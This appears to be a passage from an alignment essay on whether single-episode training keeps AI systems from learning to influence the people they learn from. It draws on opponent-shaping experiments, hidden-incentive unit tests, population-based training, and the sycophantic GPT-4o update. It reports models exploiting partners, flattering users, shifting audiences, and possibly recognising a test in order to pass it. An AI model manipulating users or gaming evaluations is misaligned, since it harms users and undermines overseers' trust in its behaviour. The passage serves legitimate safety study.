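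*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied the second approach to language models. Two copies of a small model, Google's gemma-2-2b-it, played 20-round episodes of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. One copy updated after every episode to maximise that episode's return. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes to maximise their total return.

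| Game | Both trained on single episodes | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The figures are average rewards per round. In the prisoner's dilemma, two single-episode learners ended up defecting against each other. The shaper taught its opponent to keep cooperating while the shaper itself defected almost all the time. When the opponent started out less inclined to cooperate, the shaper cooperated for longer before exploiting it. In the stag hunt, where both players gain most by choosing the same risky option, the shaper's influence made both better off.

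The shaper also had a running count of moves from earlier episodes, which the single-episode learners lacked. To test whether extra information alone could explain the result, Garcia Segura's team gave one single-episode learner a summary of the current episode, and it did not become a successful shaper. That test doesn't rule out that memory of earlier episodes contributed. The opponents were small language models with two moves to choose from, so the large gains are weak evidence of how easily a model could shape a person.

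An agent can learn to influence its partner without an objective that extends beyond one episode. Weis and colleagues trained agents on ordinary single-episode return, but each episode contained 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They first produced an agent that adapted to its partner during an episode without weight updates, then trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to push the first into cooperating on unfair terms. When the partner adapts within the episode, the influencing agent benefits before the episode ends, as in Oberman's longer sessions.

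Meanwhile, other researchers have begun training language-model agents across episodes for reasons unrelated to influence. A model that gets several attempts at a task should use the first to explore, and single-episode training gives it little reason to. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on sequences of up to three attempts. The return credited to an action in episode n is

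return = (rest of episode n) + 0.6 × (episode n + 1) + 0.6² × (episode n + 2) + …

This raised success rates by 11 percentage points on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site, compared with single-episode training on the same number of attempts.

In these tasks the environment returns to its starting state before each attempt, while the agent keeps its notes. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) also resets the environment and gives the agent the full transcript of earlier episodes. *MAGE* (2026) trains agents over several episodes against an opponent and bases the reward on the final episode, but the opponent's strategy stays fixed throughout. These agents can use early episodes to learn about their surroundings, but they have nothing to gain from trying to change those surroundings.

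If a recurring person took the place of the puzzle, the same training would give credit for changing that person. In the analyst's case, the oversimplified answer loses 1 bit at first and gains 1 bit in each of two later episodes, which Jiang's weights count at 0.6 and 0.36. The weighted gain of 0.96 bits is slightly less than the loss, but with a fourth episode, the gain would exceed the loss. The slight exaggeration from the earlier example loses about 0.005 bits and gains about 0.013 the following week. Even weighted at 0.6, the gain from that one later episode exceeds the loss.

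## Hidden incentives and the learning rules that expose them

An objective that adds up rewards across meetings explicitly rewards influence. Premise 1 is about learners without such an objective, and it holds only if the update rule responds to nothing but the current episode's loss. Krueger and colleagues built two small environments to check which learning rules behave this way. Ordinary gradient learners did, but another standard rule that also gives the future no weight sometimes learned to give up immediate reward for more reward later.

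### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued

*Auto-induced distributional shift* is Krueger's term for a change in a learner's future inputs that the learner's own outputs cause. The analyst who drops two methods after reading the machine's report is an example. To describe whether a learner takes advantage of such changes, Krueger's team use four words:

- An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's score.
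- It is *hidden* from a learner that would not learn the behaviour more often than chance, even with ample capacity and training.
- It is *revealed* to a learner that would.
- A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

Machine learning already relies on keeping some incentives hidden from models. A model has an incentive to memorise the answers to its final test, because it would score better, but developers keep the test out of the training data, so the model never learns to do it. Single-episode training is similarly meant to hide the incentive to oversimplify. Training on the ten-week total would reveal that incentive, but the machine might still not pursue it, perhaps because it could not work out which reports make the analyst more predictable.

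Krueger's team warn that developers who don't know an incentive is present, or don't know that their learning algorithm hides it, may reveal it with a change that looks harmless. In an earlier version of the work, the 2019 workshop paper *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues wrote that meta-learning, in which one learning process tunes another, can "create" a hidden incentive. In the terms of the 2020 version, the incentive was already present and meta-learning reveals it. The later wording is more accurate, because adding a second learning process doesn't change which behaviours would improve the score.

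From the outside, a hidden incentive is hard to tell apart from one that a learner has failed to pursue. If a large news recommender doesn't drive away its least predictable readers, the incentive to do so may be hidden, or the model may be too small or need more training. Krueger's team therefore made their environments so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these environments *unit tests*, after the short checks programmers run on a single piece of code. A learner fails the test if it pursues the incentive to change its future inputs.

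### A prediction that steadies the next target

In the first test, the learner receives no input and predicts two numbers at every step. Both numbers come from bell curves centred on zero, and the loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for each is zero.

The second number always has a variance of 1. The variance of the first depends on a hidden state, which depends on the learner's previous output. If the learner predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly zero at the next step. Otherwise it varies as usual.

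Suppose both numbers usually have a variance of 1, and the loss is the sum of the two squared errors. Honest predictions of zero then give an average loss of 2 per step. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number adds slightly more than 0.25 to the loss. The learner's average loss is therefore slightly more than 2.25 the first time it does this, and slightly more than 1.25 at each later step for as long as it continues. Over ten steps, the total is about 13.5 with investment and 20 with honesty.

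For an imitator, the hidden state corresponds to the demonstrator's habits, and the first number corresponds to what the demonstrator does. The prediction of the second number corresponds to an output that also happens to influence those habits. The influence lasts only one step, so the learner has to accept the penalty for it repeatedly, whereas one misleading report changed the analyst permanently.

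Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent passed this test. The update to the second prediction depends only on that prediction and the second number, not on the first number, where all the gains occur. On average, the update moves the prediction towards zero.

However, this result only weakly supports premise 1, because the threshold at 0.5 means that a prediction of 0.1 has no more effect on the next state than a prediction of zero. Following the slope of its *total* loss would therefore not lead a learner away from the honest answer, and a learner that did so would probably pass too if it started near zero. The test is better at detecting processes that compare whole learners and keep the ones with the lowest loss.

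### A dilemma against one's own last move

The second test has no such threshold. An agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma in which its opponent is itself one step earlier. The agent's reward depends on its current move and its previous one:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by one point at the next step. An agent that mostly cooperates fails because it gives up reward now for a larger reward later.

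The same numbers could describe an analyst whose habits last a week. Suppose the machine's loss on an accurate report is 2 bits if last week's report was also accurate and 1 bit if last week's was simplified, and that its loss on a simplified report is always half a bit higher than on an accurate one. Subtracting each loss from 1.5 gives the table above, with "simplify" in place of "cooperate".

If the agent cooperates in a fraction q of steps, its long-run average reward is

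average reward = q − q/2 − 1/2 = (q − 1)/2

An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The average rises steadily with q, so an agent that followed the gradient of its long-run reward would end up always cooperating. But at any given step, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating.

The agent cannot see its previous move. Its whole policy is one adjustable number, which sets the probability of defecting. Krueger's team trained it with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, and set the discount factor to zero so that each update used only the current reward. These agents learned to defect, and the incentive to cooperate almost never showed up in their behaviour. (When the team added an outer loop that copied the more successful agents over the less successful ones, many agents cooperated.)

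### Why the inherited point cancels

An agent that has just cooperated earns an extra point whatever it does next. The REINFORCE update shows why training doesn't gradually favour agents that keep earning this point.

Let p be the probability of cooperating. After each move, the algorithm multiplies the reward by a factor that makes the chosen move more likely. If a positive update means a shift towards cooperation, the factor is 1 − p after cooperating and −p after defecting. For an agent that cooperates half the time, the updates (before scaling by the learning rate) are:

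| Previous move | Update if it cooperates | Update if it defects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25 | −0.125 |
| Cooperated | 0 × 0.5 = 0 | 0.5 × −0.5 = −0.25 | −0.125 |

The previous move changes the individual updates but not their average, which favours defection by the same amount in both rows. The inherited point strengthens whichever move the agent happens to make. Since the agent draws that move afresh from its policy, the average effect of the point is

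p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × (−p) = 0

Only the immediate cost of cooperating is left, and it contributes −½p(1 − p), which always pushes towards defection.

This resolves Carlsmith's doubt about whether episodes that go better than expected could reinforce giving. The earlier calculation dealt with an agent that gives half the time, but the cancellation holds for any probability of giving. It also holds when the agent's expectations are badly wrong early in training. The algorithm subtracts the agent's expectation from the reward, and as long as it fixes that expectation before drawing the move, the subtraction has zero effect on average for the same reason.

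The same cancellation would occur even if the agent could remember its previous move and use it to choose the next one. It would apply separately after each remembered history.

But the cancellation holds only on average. In the table above, the random part of each update is a little over twice as large as the systematic push towards defection. In Carlsmith's game, it is ten times as large as the systematic push for an agent that gives half the time and subtracts its expected reward. Krueger's test is therefore fairly easy. An agent in Carlsmith's game could drift towards giving for a long time by chance, although nothing would systematically keep it there.

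The result also depends on leaving the next step's reward out of the update. If the algorithm counted that reward with a weight of w, the average update would be (w − ½)p(1 − p), and the agent would learn to cooperate once w exceeded one half. If cooperating lowered the current reward by only a tenth of a point, any weight above one tenth would be enough.

### How a running average can reward investment

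Q-learning instead keeps an estimate, called a *Q-value*, of how much reward each action brings, and usually chooses the action with the highest estimate. With a discount factor of zero, an action's Q-value in Krueger's version is the average reward the agent has received when taking it. The agent explores by choosing at random in 10 percent of steps, so it takes the action with the lower estimate about 5 percent of the time.

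If each action were equally likely to follow cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the agent would learn to defect. But an agent that usually takes the action with the highest Q-value tends to repeat itself. Most of its cooperative moves follow other cooperative moves and therefore receive the inherited point. As a result, the Q-value for cooperating now includes a reward that the previous move earned.

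This can happen even if the agent keeps no record of past moves. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) points out that a Q-learner's actions depend on the whole history of play, because that history shapes the estimates it acts on.

In Krueger's experiments, 10 of 30 Q-learning agents came to cooperate most of the time, and the other 20 learned to defect. In the runs that the team plotted in detail, the cooperative agents did so in about 80 to 90 percent of steps, and their two Q-values stayed close together at around −0.07. When the team ran the experiments for 50,000 steps instead of 3,000, some agents were still cooperating at the end, though the team did not prove that they would continue indefinitely.

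The failures occurred only when Krueger's team gave each agent one artificial memory of defecting after a defection, for a reward of −0.5, and set the previous move to "cooperate" before the first step. Without this start, the agents always learned to defect. The experiment therefore proves that an agent with a zero discount factor can learn to invest, but the one-in-three failure rate is weak evidence of how often this would happen in practice.

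### Cooperation that keeps breaking down

Economists have found the same effect while studying whether pricing algorithms can collude. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, analysed two Q-learners that play a prisoner's dilemma against each other without memory of past moves. In simulations the learners often cooperated, with occasional lapses, even though defecting always gave a higher reward in any single round. The simulated learners used a discount factor of 0.9, but this could not favour cooperation because the future term in the update was the same for both actions.

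The process that Banchio and Mantegazza describe also fits an agent playing against its previous self. While the agent cooperates, its rare exploratory defections earn high rewards, so the Q-value for defection rises until it exceeds the Q-value for cooperation. The agent then switches to defecting. The first defection yields a reward of 0.5, but the following ones yield −0.5, so the Q-value for defection soon drops. The Q-value for cooperation barely changes during this time because the agent rarely cooperates and so rarely updates it. Once the Q-value for defection falls below it, the agent goes back to cooperating.

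Krueger's payoffs correspond to one version of the game that Banchio and Mantegazza solved. With 10 percent exploration, their formulas predict that both Q-values will settle near −0.05 and that the agent will cooperate about 89 percent of the time, which is close to what Krueger's team observed. The prediction implies roughly this mix of experience:

| Current move | After cooperating | After defecting | Average reward |
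|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 95% of cases, reward 0 | 5% of cases, reward −1 | −0.05 |
| Defect | 45% of cases, reward 0.5 | 55% of cases, reward −0.5 | −0.05 |

Defecting scores half a point more than cooperating in both columns, but the averages are equal because cooperation happens much more often in the better situation. This is Simpson's paradox. An analyst's machine that kept one running average of its loss for accurate reports and another for simplified reports could be misled in the same way. It could end up simplifying its reports in nearly nine weeks out of ten, even though it never counts a future week's savings.

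The theory also explains why the starting point mattered. Below a certain rate of exploration, the learners can end up either defecting or cycling through cooperation, depending on their initial Q-values. Above that rate, they always end up defecting. (Banchio and Mantegazza prove this for a continuous-time approximation in which both players start with the same estimates.) If c is the immediate cost of cooperating and b is the later benefit, their threshold is equivalent to

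exploration threshold = 1 − √(c/b)

For Krueger's payoffs, this threshold is about 0.29, well above the 0.1 that the team used. An agent exploring at the threshold would take the action it rates lower about once every seven steps. The less an agent gives up by cooperating, the more exploration is needed to prevent it from doing so. If cooperating gave up only a tenth of what it later returned, the threshold would be about 0.68. That much exploration would make a system much less useful to people who rely on it for good answers.

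Another remedy is to update the estimates for all actions at the same speed, however rarely the agent takes each one. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that learners of this kind avoid the cycles. In Krueger's game, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating whatever the previous move, so the gap between the two Q-values would then always move towards half a point. A designer could also remove the confusion by letting the agent see its previous move and keep separate Q-values for each possible previous move. That is easy when the hidden state is a single move, but a demonstrator's habits are much harder to observe.

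Even without these remedies, a Q-learner cannot settle into permanent cooperation. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises a general result about environments that respond to an agent's policy. In these environments, agents that learn the values of actions can converge only to *ratifiable* policies, which roughly means policies whose actions still look best by the values the agent learns while following them. Constant cooperation is not ratifiable, because the agent earns half a point more whenever it tries defecting. The result limits how steadily the agent can cooperate, but a machine that simplified its reports most weeks could still change the analyst a great deal.

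### What the tests can say about a language model

The Q-learning result is easy to overlook. *Non-myopia stories*, an online post about how models might come to care about later episodes, said one reason to expect myopia was that nobody had demonstrated non-myopia without meta-learning. A reader replied that Krueger's Q-learner had demonstrated it.

For premise 1, this means that a zero discount factor does not establish that a learner is myopic. Krueger's two kinds of agent had the same rewards and discount factor, but some of the Q-learners learned to invest and none of the other agents did. The premise is more secure for the imitator in the analyst example, if it learns by gradient descent on its prediction loss, than for a system that chooses among kinds of output by their average past results.

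*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, a later post by one of the paper's authors, suggests running the second test on large language models. It uses "consequence-blind" for a system that does not pursue incentives to influence its environment. The post argues that ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, should produce such a system but might not, because the model could, for example, imitate people in its training data who plan ahead.

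The unit tests are difficult to apply to a pretrained model because they evaluate learning algorithms, and the model arrives with whatever it has already learned. Someone could explain the game to the model in a prompt, but the outcome might depend heavily on the wording. The post's author prefers to fine-tune the model on the game with a zero discount factor. If the model still learned to cooperate, the author would consider this fairly strong evidence that it was dangerous, because training would have been pushing it towards defection. The post reports no results. The author also notes that a capable model might recognise the test, since the original paper is probably in its training data, and defect to pass.

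## Population-based training and other selection among learners

Developers often train several versions of a model, compare them and keep the best. This comparison can reward behavior that lowers later losses, even if no single update rewarded it. The argument therefore needs premise 2, which says that no outer process selects among learners based on losses that earlier influence has lowered. Krueger and colleagues tested what happens when this premise is false. They took learners that had passed their two unit tests and added a standard selection procedure, leaving the updates unchanged.

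### Copying the best learners

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, designed the procedure to tune the settings of a training run, such as the size of each update, while the run is still going. An *inner loop* updates each learner as usual, and an *outer loop* compares whole learners:

1. Many learners train in parallel, each with its own settings.
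2. After an *interval*, a fixed number of ordinary updates, the outer loop scores every learner.
3. Each learner in the bottom 20 percent becomes a copy of one drawn at random from the top 20 percent. The copy includes the settings and the weights, which are the model's internal numbers.
4. The outer loop multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and training resumes.

The outer loop can select learners by a different measure from the one their updates optimise. For example, Jaderberg's team trained translation models by gradient descent but selected among them by BLEU, a measure of translation quality that training usually can't optimise directly.

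Population-based training copies weights between learners, so it can pass on what a learner has learned, which an ordinary hyperparameter search cannot do. In the game-playing experiments, copies of agents that had been lucky in their exploration spread quickly through the population. A habit of influencing a person could spread the same way, even if it began by chance.

### Myopic learners that began to invest

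Krueger and colleagues scored each learner only on its loss or reward at the last step of the interval. Without the outer loop, learners almost never gave up immediate performance for a later gain. With it, gradient learners in the prediction test often accepted a worse second prediction to steady the next target, and agents in the prisoner's dilemma often cooperated with their future selves.

The team compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners and found more failures in larger populations and with shorter intervals between comparisons of the learners. The effect of the interval makes sense because ordinary updates make learners less inclined to invest, and a longer interval allows more of these updates before the next comparison.

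Population size matters because selection can only copy what some learner already does. Each agent in the prisoner's dilemma starts with a random tendency to cooperate, and about 1.4 percent of them cooperate more than 90 percent of the time at the start. A population of 1,000 would contain about 14 such agents, while a population of 10 would usually contain none. Similarly, in the prediction test, no gradient leads a learner towards the threshold of 0.5, but the outer loop can still select a learner whose prediction has drifted past it by the time of a comparison, and one such learner is enough.

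### Why comparing scores rewards past investment

One explanation is that the outer loop covers a longer span than a single update, so a learner can sacrifice reward early in an interval of several steps and score better at the end. Carlsmith gives a deliberately unrealistic example in which 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, with ordinary updates along the way, and the developer keeps the agent that does best in the final game. Selection would then favour an agent that gave up reward in earlier games to do better in the last.

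Scoring only the end also leaves out any early loss that reduces a machine's later losses. Suppose a company gives each of several machines its own analyst and compares the machines' losses in week ten. The machine that oversimplified in week one now loses 1 bit, and the honest machine loses 2. The comparison doesn't include the extra bit that the first machine lost in week one.

Krueger's team also saw agents cooperate when the interval was a single step, so a longer span can't explain every failure. Cooperating in a one-step interval lowers the score for that interval, and the benefit comes only after it ends. The team attributes the cooperation to a correlation between an agent's present policy and the state it inherited. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated just before, so it probably starts with the extra point.

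In the earlier formula for average reward, q − q/2 − 1/2, q is the rate of cooperation, the first term is the inherited point, and the second is the reward lost by cooperating. A comparison between agents with different values of q includes both terms, so average reward rises by half a point as q goes from 0 to 1.

In a policy-gradient update, by contrast, the inherited point cancels on average, leaving only the reward lost by cooperating. The same payoffs therefore produce a slope of −1/2 within each agent and +1/2 between agents.

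### Five agents at interval 1

To show how selection can preserve cooperation at this shortest interval, Krueger and colleagues describe five agents that always cooperate and receive no ordinary updates. One of them, A, suddenly switches to always defecting. After every step, the outer loop replaces the worst agent with a copy of the best. The first two steps in the table come from the paper, and the rest follow from the same rules. Where agents tie, the table shows one possible choice.

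| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Agents C, D and E | Outer loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies A onto B |
| 2 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies B onto A |
| 3 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies C onto A |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies C onto A |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies C onto B |
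| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies C onto B |
| 7 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | |

An agent benefits from defecting only if the previous move was cooperative. When the outer loop copies A onto B, the new defector inherits B's history and gets that benefit once. By step 3, both defectors are experiencing the effects of their own earlier defection, and the cooperators start to replace them.

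The example shows how cooperation survives, but not how it starts. A lone cooperator among five defectors would score −1 on its first move, and the outer loop would immediately overwrite it. In the experiments, some agents cooperated from the beginning because their starting policies were random.

### Separating the two explanations

To test the longer span by itself, Krueger's team replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE, the policy gradient method also used in the inner loop. The outer loop adjusted the agent's policy to raise its total reward over the last T steps, where T is the interval. The agents now became non-myopic only when T was greater than 1.

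The payoffs suggest why. Every cooperative move in the interval costs half a point, and all but the last return a full point before the interval ends. Leaving out whatever the agent inherited at the start, cooperating throughout instead of defecting gains

(T − 1) × 1 − T × ½ = T/2 − 1

This is −0.5 for one step, zero for two and 4 for ten. At an interval of one, both loops push towards defection. At intervals longer than two, the outer loop pushes towards cooperation, though it still has to outweigh the inner loop's push towards defection.

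The Q-learner that sometimes cooperated is the opposite control. It had no outer loop and gave later rewards no weight, so it could only have been exploiting the correlation between its policy and its inherited state. Either mechanism can therefore make a supposedly myopic system invest, so checking how many steps a selection process scores isn't enough to establish premise 2.

### A simulated news feed

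The unit tests have at most two numbers to adjust, so Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender, a small neural network, predicted which article each visitor would click, and the site displayed that article at the top. Seeing an article increased a user type's interest in similar ones. User types that liked what they saw visited more often, while others visited less often.

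The recommender could therefore raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better, by changing what people liked or by changing who came back. Gradient descent trained it only to predict clicks. The team ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders that started with identical audiences. In one version, the outer loop replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate ones every 10 steps. It did not change their settings, so any effect came from copying weights.

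Selection made the recommenders more accurate sooner. It also made the audience and its interests change faster, and made those interests change more overall. The audience usually collapsed to a single user type within a few hundred steps.

A more accurate recommender might shift its audience more just because it is better at finding articles people like, so the team compared drift at equal accuracy. Below about 60 percent accuracy, the recommenders under selection caused less drift than the others, and above it they caused more. The team concluded that only relatively strong learners exploit the incentive that the outer loop reveals.

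That reading is plausible, since more drift at the same accuracy suggests that more of the accuracy comes from easier users. But accuracy depends partly on drift, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate skill from influence. A further control that overwrote recommenders at random would show how much of the extra drift comes from selection and how much from moving recommenders between audiences.

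The simulation is also weaker evidence about one recurring demonstrator than about many. The results held only when the mix of users changed faster than the interests of each user type, and the main experiments set the first rate ten times as high as the second. A company with many demonstrators could see a similar effect if the least predictable ones stopped coming back, even if no individual changed.

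### When a real comparison credits influence

Whether an ordinary development process breaks premise 2 depends on which people the candidate models interacted with before being compared. If all the models advise the same analyst, and one of them oversimplifies so that the analyst narrows down to two methods, every model gets an easier task. The model that oversimplified takes the loss alone but shares the gain with its rivals, so it ends up behind them. If each model has a separate analyst, the one that oversimplifies keeps the gain to itself.

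If developers compare candidates on recordings made before any of them existed, no candidate can gain from influencing the analyst. Searching over settings, or choosing between *checkpoints* (copies of a model saved at different points in training), then doesn't reward influence. Fresh recordings weaken this protection, because if the analyst's recent work reflects the machine now in use, a new candidate that resembles that machine will have an advantage.

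Selection can also undo premise 1 if it controls the span of consequences that each update responds to. Jaderberg and colleagues let their outer loop tune how many steps of play each update covered. On one maze level, it gradually raised this number, which helped the agents learn to remember where the goal was. That was a legitimate improvement, and no person was involved. But if an imitator learns from a recurring demonstrator, an outer loop with the same control could lengthen the span because doing so lowers the loss.

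Population-based training can itself be short-sighted. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) notes that its greedy choices can worsen later performance. Good hand-tuned schedules keep updates large for much of training before shrinking them, and selection on current accuracy tends to miss the benefit of waiting. It could miss slow influence for the same reason. If the company compared its machines every week, an oversimplifying machine would lose 3 bits in its first week, and the company would overwrite it before the analyst's new habits made up the loss. Comparisons every two weeks would record a 1-bit loss instead. Short intervals made investment more common in the unit tests, where the return came after one step, but they could prevent investment when the person changes slowly.

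### Versions that users come back to

Live product tests meet the conditions for crediting influence. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the new or old version of a product, then compares how the two groups behave. Each version has its own users, who usually encounter it more than once before the company counts the results.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions. The reinforcement learning was myopic in a fairly strong sense, because it took a fixed piece of conversation and optimised only the next response. The live tests, however, ran for seven days and typically gave each version 10 percent of the traffic. The two main measures were how regularly people used the chatbots during the week and how much they used them, counting only those who used them at all.

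Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch improved on the baseline. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in regularity and 19.4 percent in amount of use. The test results also shaped the training method. For example, Nie and colleagues switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm because it produced more engagement.

Live selection can override the inner objective, as happened with version 12. The preference model, which scored single responses, rated version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7 percent of comparisons on user conversations, well above the usual range. But in a week-long live test, usage fell by 2.9 percent. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the preference model, and it set a limit of 65 percent on this win rate for later versions.

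Carlsmith uses the term "grad student descent" for researchers' habit of trying different learning algorithms and keeping whichever work best. This process usually selects training recipes rather than weights, but the effect can be similar. If a recipe tends to produce models that change their users in ways that raise the score, researchers may keep it without knowing why it did well.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

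The best-documented example of a live test leading a developer to choose the wrong version is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company chose its updates. Researchers tested many small changes to training separately and combined them into a candidate. The candidate went through automated evaluations, safety checks, trials by expert staff and a small A/B test that measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some experts thought the model "felt" slightly off. The company launched it anyway because users in the A/B test seemed to like it.

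According to later reporting, return visits also influenced the decision. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) write that engineers created many versions and kept a handful based on their scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees told them that one version, known internally as HH, won the A/B test because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. By then, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure at the company.

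Whether a user returns the next day depends on how the previous conversation affected them, so this was selection on an effect that reached past a single conversation. But this doesn't show that selection created the sycophancy. OpenAI attributes the problem largely to training, where a new reward based on users' ratings had weakened the main reward signal. Flattery can earn a thumbs-up immediately, without relying on a later payoff. The live test then favoured a version that training had already made sycophantic.

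Return rates also reward honest usefulness. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. It also says the company is improving how it measures long-term usefulness, rather than only whether a user liked an answer in the moment. Measuring over a longer period should catch more of the flattery that people come to regret, but it also gives the outer loop more time to credit a version for making people dependent on it.

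Experimental evidence suggests that user choice doesn't favour ever more flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants who didn't know which model or prompt they had used said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a future task. They preferred newer models to older ones but didn't want more sycophancy than the baseline had. The researchers note that this would be consistent with companies having already tuned their models to the level of sycophancy users like. Participants chose after a task, though, so this is little evidence of what people would choose after weeks with a chatbot that had changed their habits.

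None of these companies reports selecting versions for making users more predictable. The product tests show that outer loops can score people whom a model has already influenced. The evidence that such loops favour imitators that narrow their demonstrator's behaviour comes from the simulations.

### How strong is the selection?

Carlsmith argues that outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent, depending on the details. He thinks the pressure from researchers' choices among algorithms is weak enough to ignore when estimating how likely training is to produce a scheming model.

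The small number of choices supports his view. Picking one of eight candidates supplies at most 3 bits of information, and Meta deployed only eight versions in about nine months after launch. Gradient descent, by contrast, calculates how to change every weight at every update. Krueger's outer loop did overcome the gradient, but in models with one or two parameters, with frequent comparisons and up to 1,000 learners. Developers don't build large language models by training 1,000 complete copies and overwriting a fifth of them every few updates.

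Noise weakens selection further. In the earlier example of slight exaggeration, the shift in the analyst's habits reduced the following week's loss by about 0.013 bits. If a company compared one week's loss between analysts who had shifted this way and analysts who hadn't, it would need about 4,800 analysts in each group for that difference to reach two standard errors. A comparison of a few machines with one analyst each would depend almost entirely on luck.

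Large products don't have that limitation. *SERM* (2026), which describes a model for judging the relevance of search results, reports a live test in which 14-day retention rose by 0.0359 percent (p = 0.028). A test this sensitive could also detect a slight change in people's habits, if the company measured it.

Even so, weak selection should produce only a small distortion when the gradient opposes it. In the analyst example, if selection gives the following week's savings one hundredth of the weight that the gradient gives this week's loss, the two pressures balance when the machine exaggerates each favoured method by about 0.02 percentage points. At first, this exaggeration would shift the analyst's use of each favoured method by roughly 0.6 percentage points a year.

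Selection can still favour behaviour that is worse for each learner individually. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a *lineage*, a population of copies of one agent. In its example, the environment rewards one action in 80 percent of generations and another in the remaining 20 percent, and copies that choose wrongly leave no descendants. A single copy does best by always choosing the action that is rewarded more often, which succeeds 80 percent of the time. A lineage whose copies all do this dies out the first time the environment rewards the other action. The fastest-growing lineage divides its copies 80 to 20 between the two actions, even though each copy then succeeds only 68 percent of the time.

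This supports the general point that selection among copies can favour something other than the best score for each copy. But the mechanism differs from the one that threatens premise 2, because the agents Brennan and colleagues model spread a shared risk and have no influence over what the environment rewards. Population-based training also overwrites only the worst fifth of learners at a time, so one bad round doesn't wipe out a lineage.

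Carlsmith's view is most convincing for a pure imitator, whose loss penalises every departure from the honest answer. It is less reassuring where the inner objective doesn't penalise the influence or, as with GPT-4o's ratings, already rewards it. In those cases, a single choice among a few versions can matter a great deal, because the versions may differ widely and the chosen one goes to hundreds of millions of people.

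## Learned aims that reach beyond the episode

Even if the analyst's machine learns only from the current week's loss and nobody compares it with other machines, it might still aim at lower losses in later weeks. Training changes a model's weights until its outputs score well, but models with different aims can produce the same outputs. Premise 3, that the trained model acquires no aims reaching past the episode, is therefore a claim about the model's internals, and the score doesn't show whether it is true.

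Xu and Hubinger distinguish myopic training from myopic cognition in *Open Problems with Myopia*. Myopic training scores and updates a model on the current episode alone. A trained model has myopic cognition if its own reasoning gives no weight to anything after the current episode. They write that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but is not sufficient for it, and that it is still unclear exactly what myopic cognition is.

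A model can learn to care about what happens after an episode even if its score depends only on what happens within it. Carlsmith points out that natural selection can't respond to events a trillion years from now, yet some people care about the very distant future. He also describes how a model might learn to pursue gold coins before it knows that its training consists of episodes. "Get gold coins in this episode" and "get gold coins" earn the same reward as long as the model never has to choose between coins now and coins later, so training doesn't favour the aim that is limited to the episode. The aim "predict this analyst well" also has no time limit.

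### An aim that ignores its own influence

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) describes a predictor that learns from randomly chosen episodes in which nobody sees its output. In the comments, Dai proposed that training should produce a model that minimises the actual distance between its output and the *training label*, which for an imitator is what the person did. Dai then noticed that such a model could also shrink the distance by changing the label. Dai wrote that designers want a model that minimises this distance "while pretending that it has no causal influence on the training label". Dai called this a rather unnatural kind of agent and wondered whether it was still feasible to train one.

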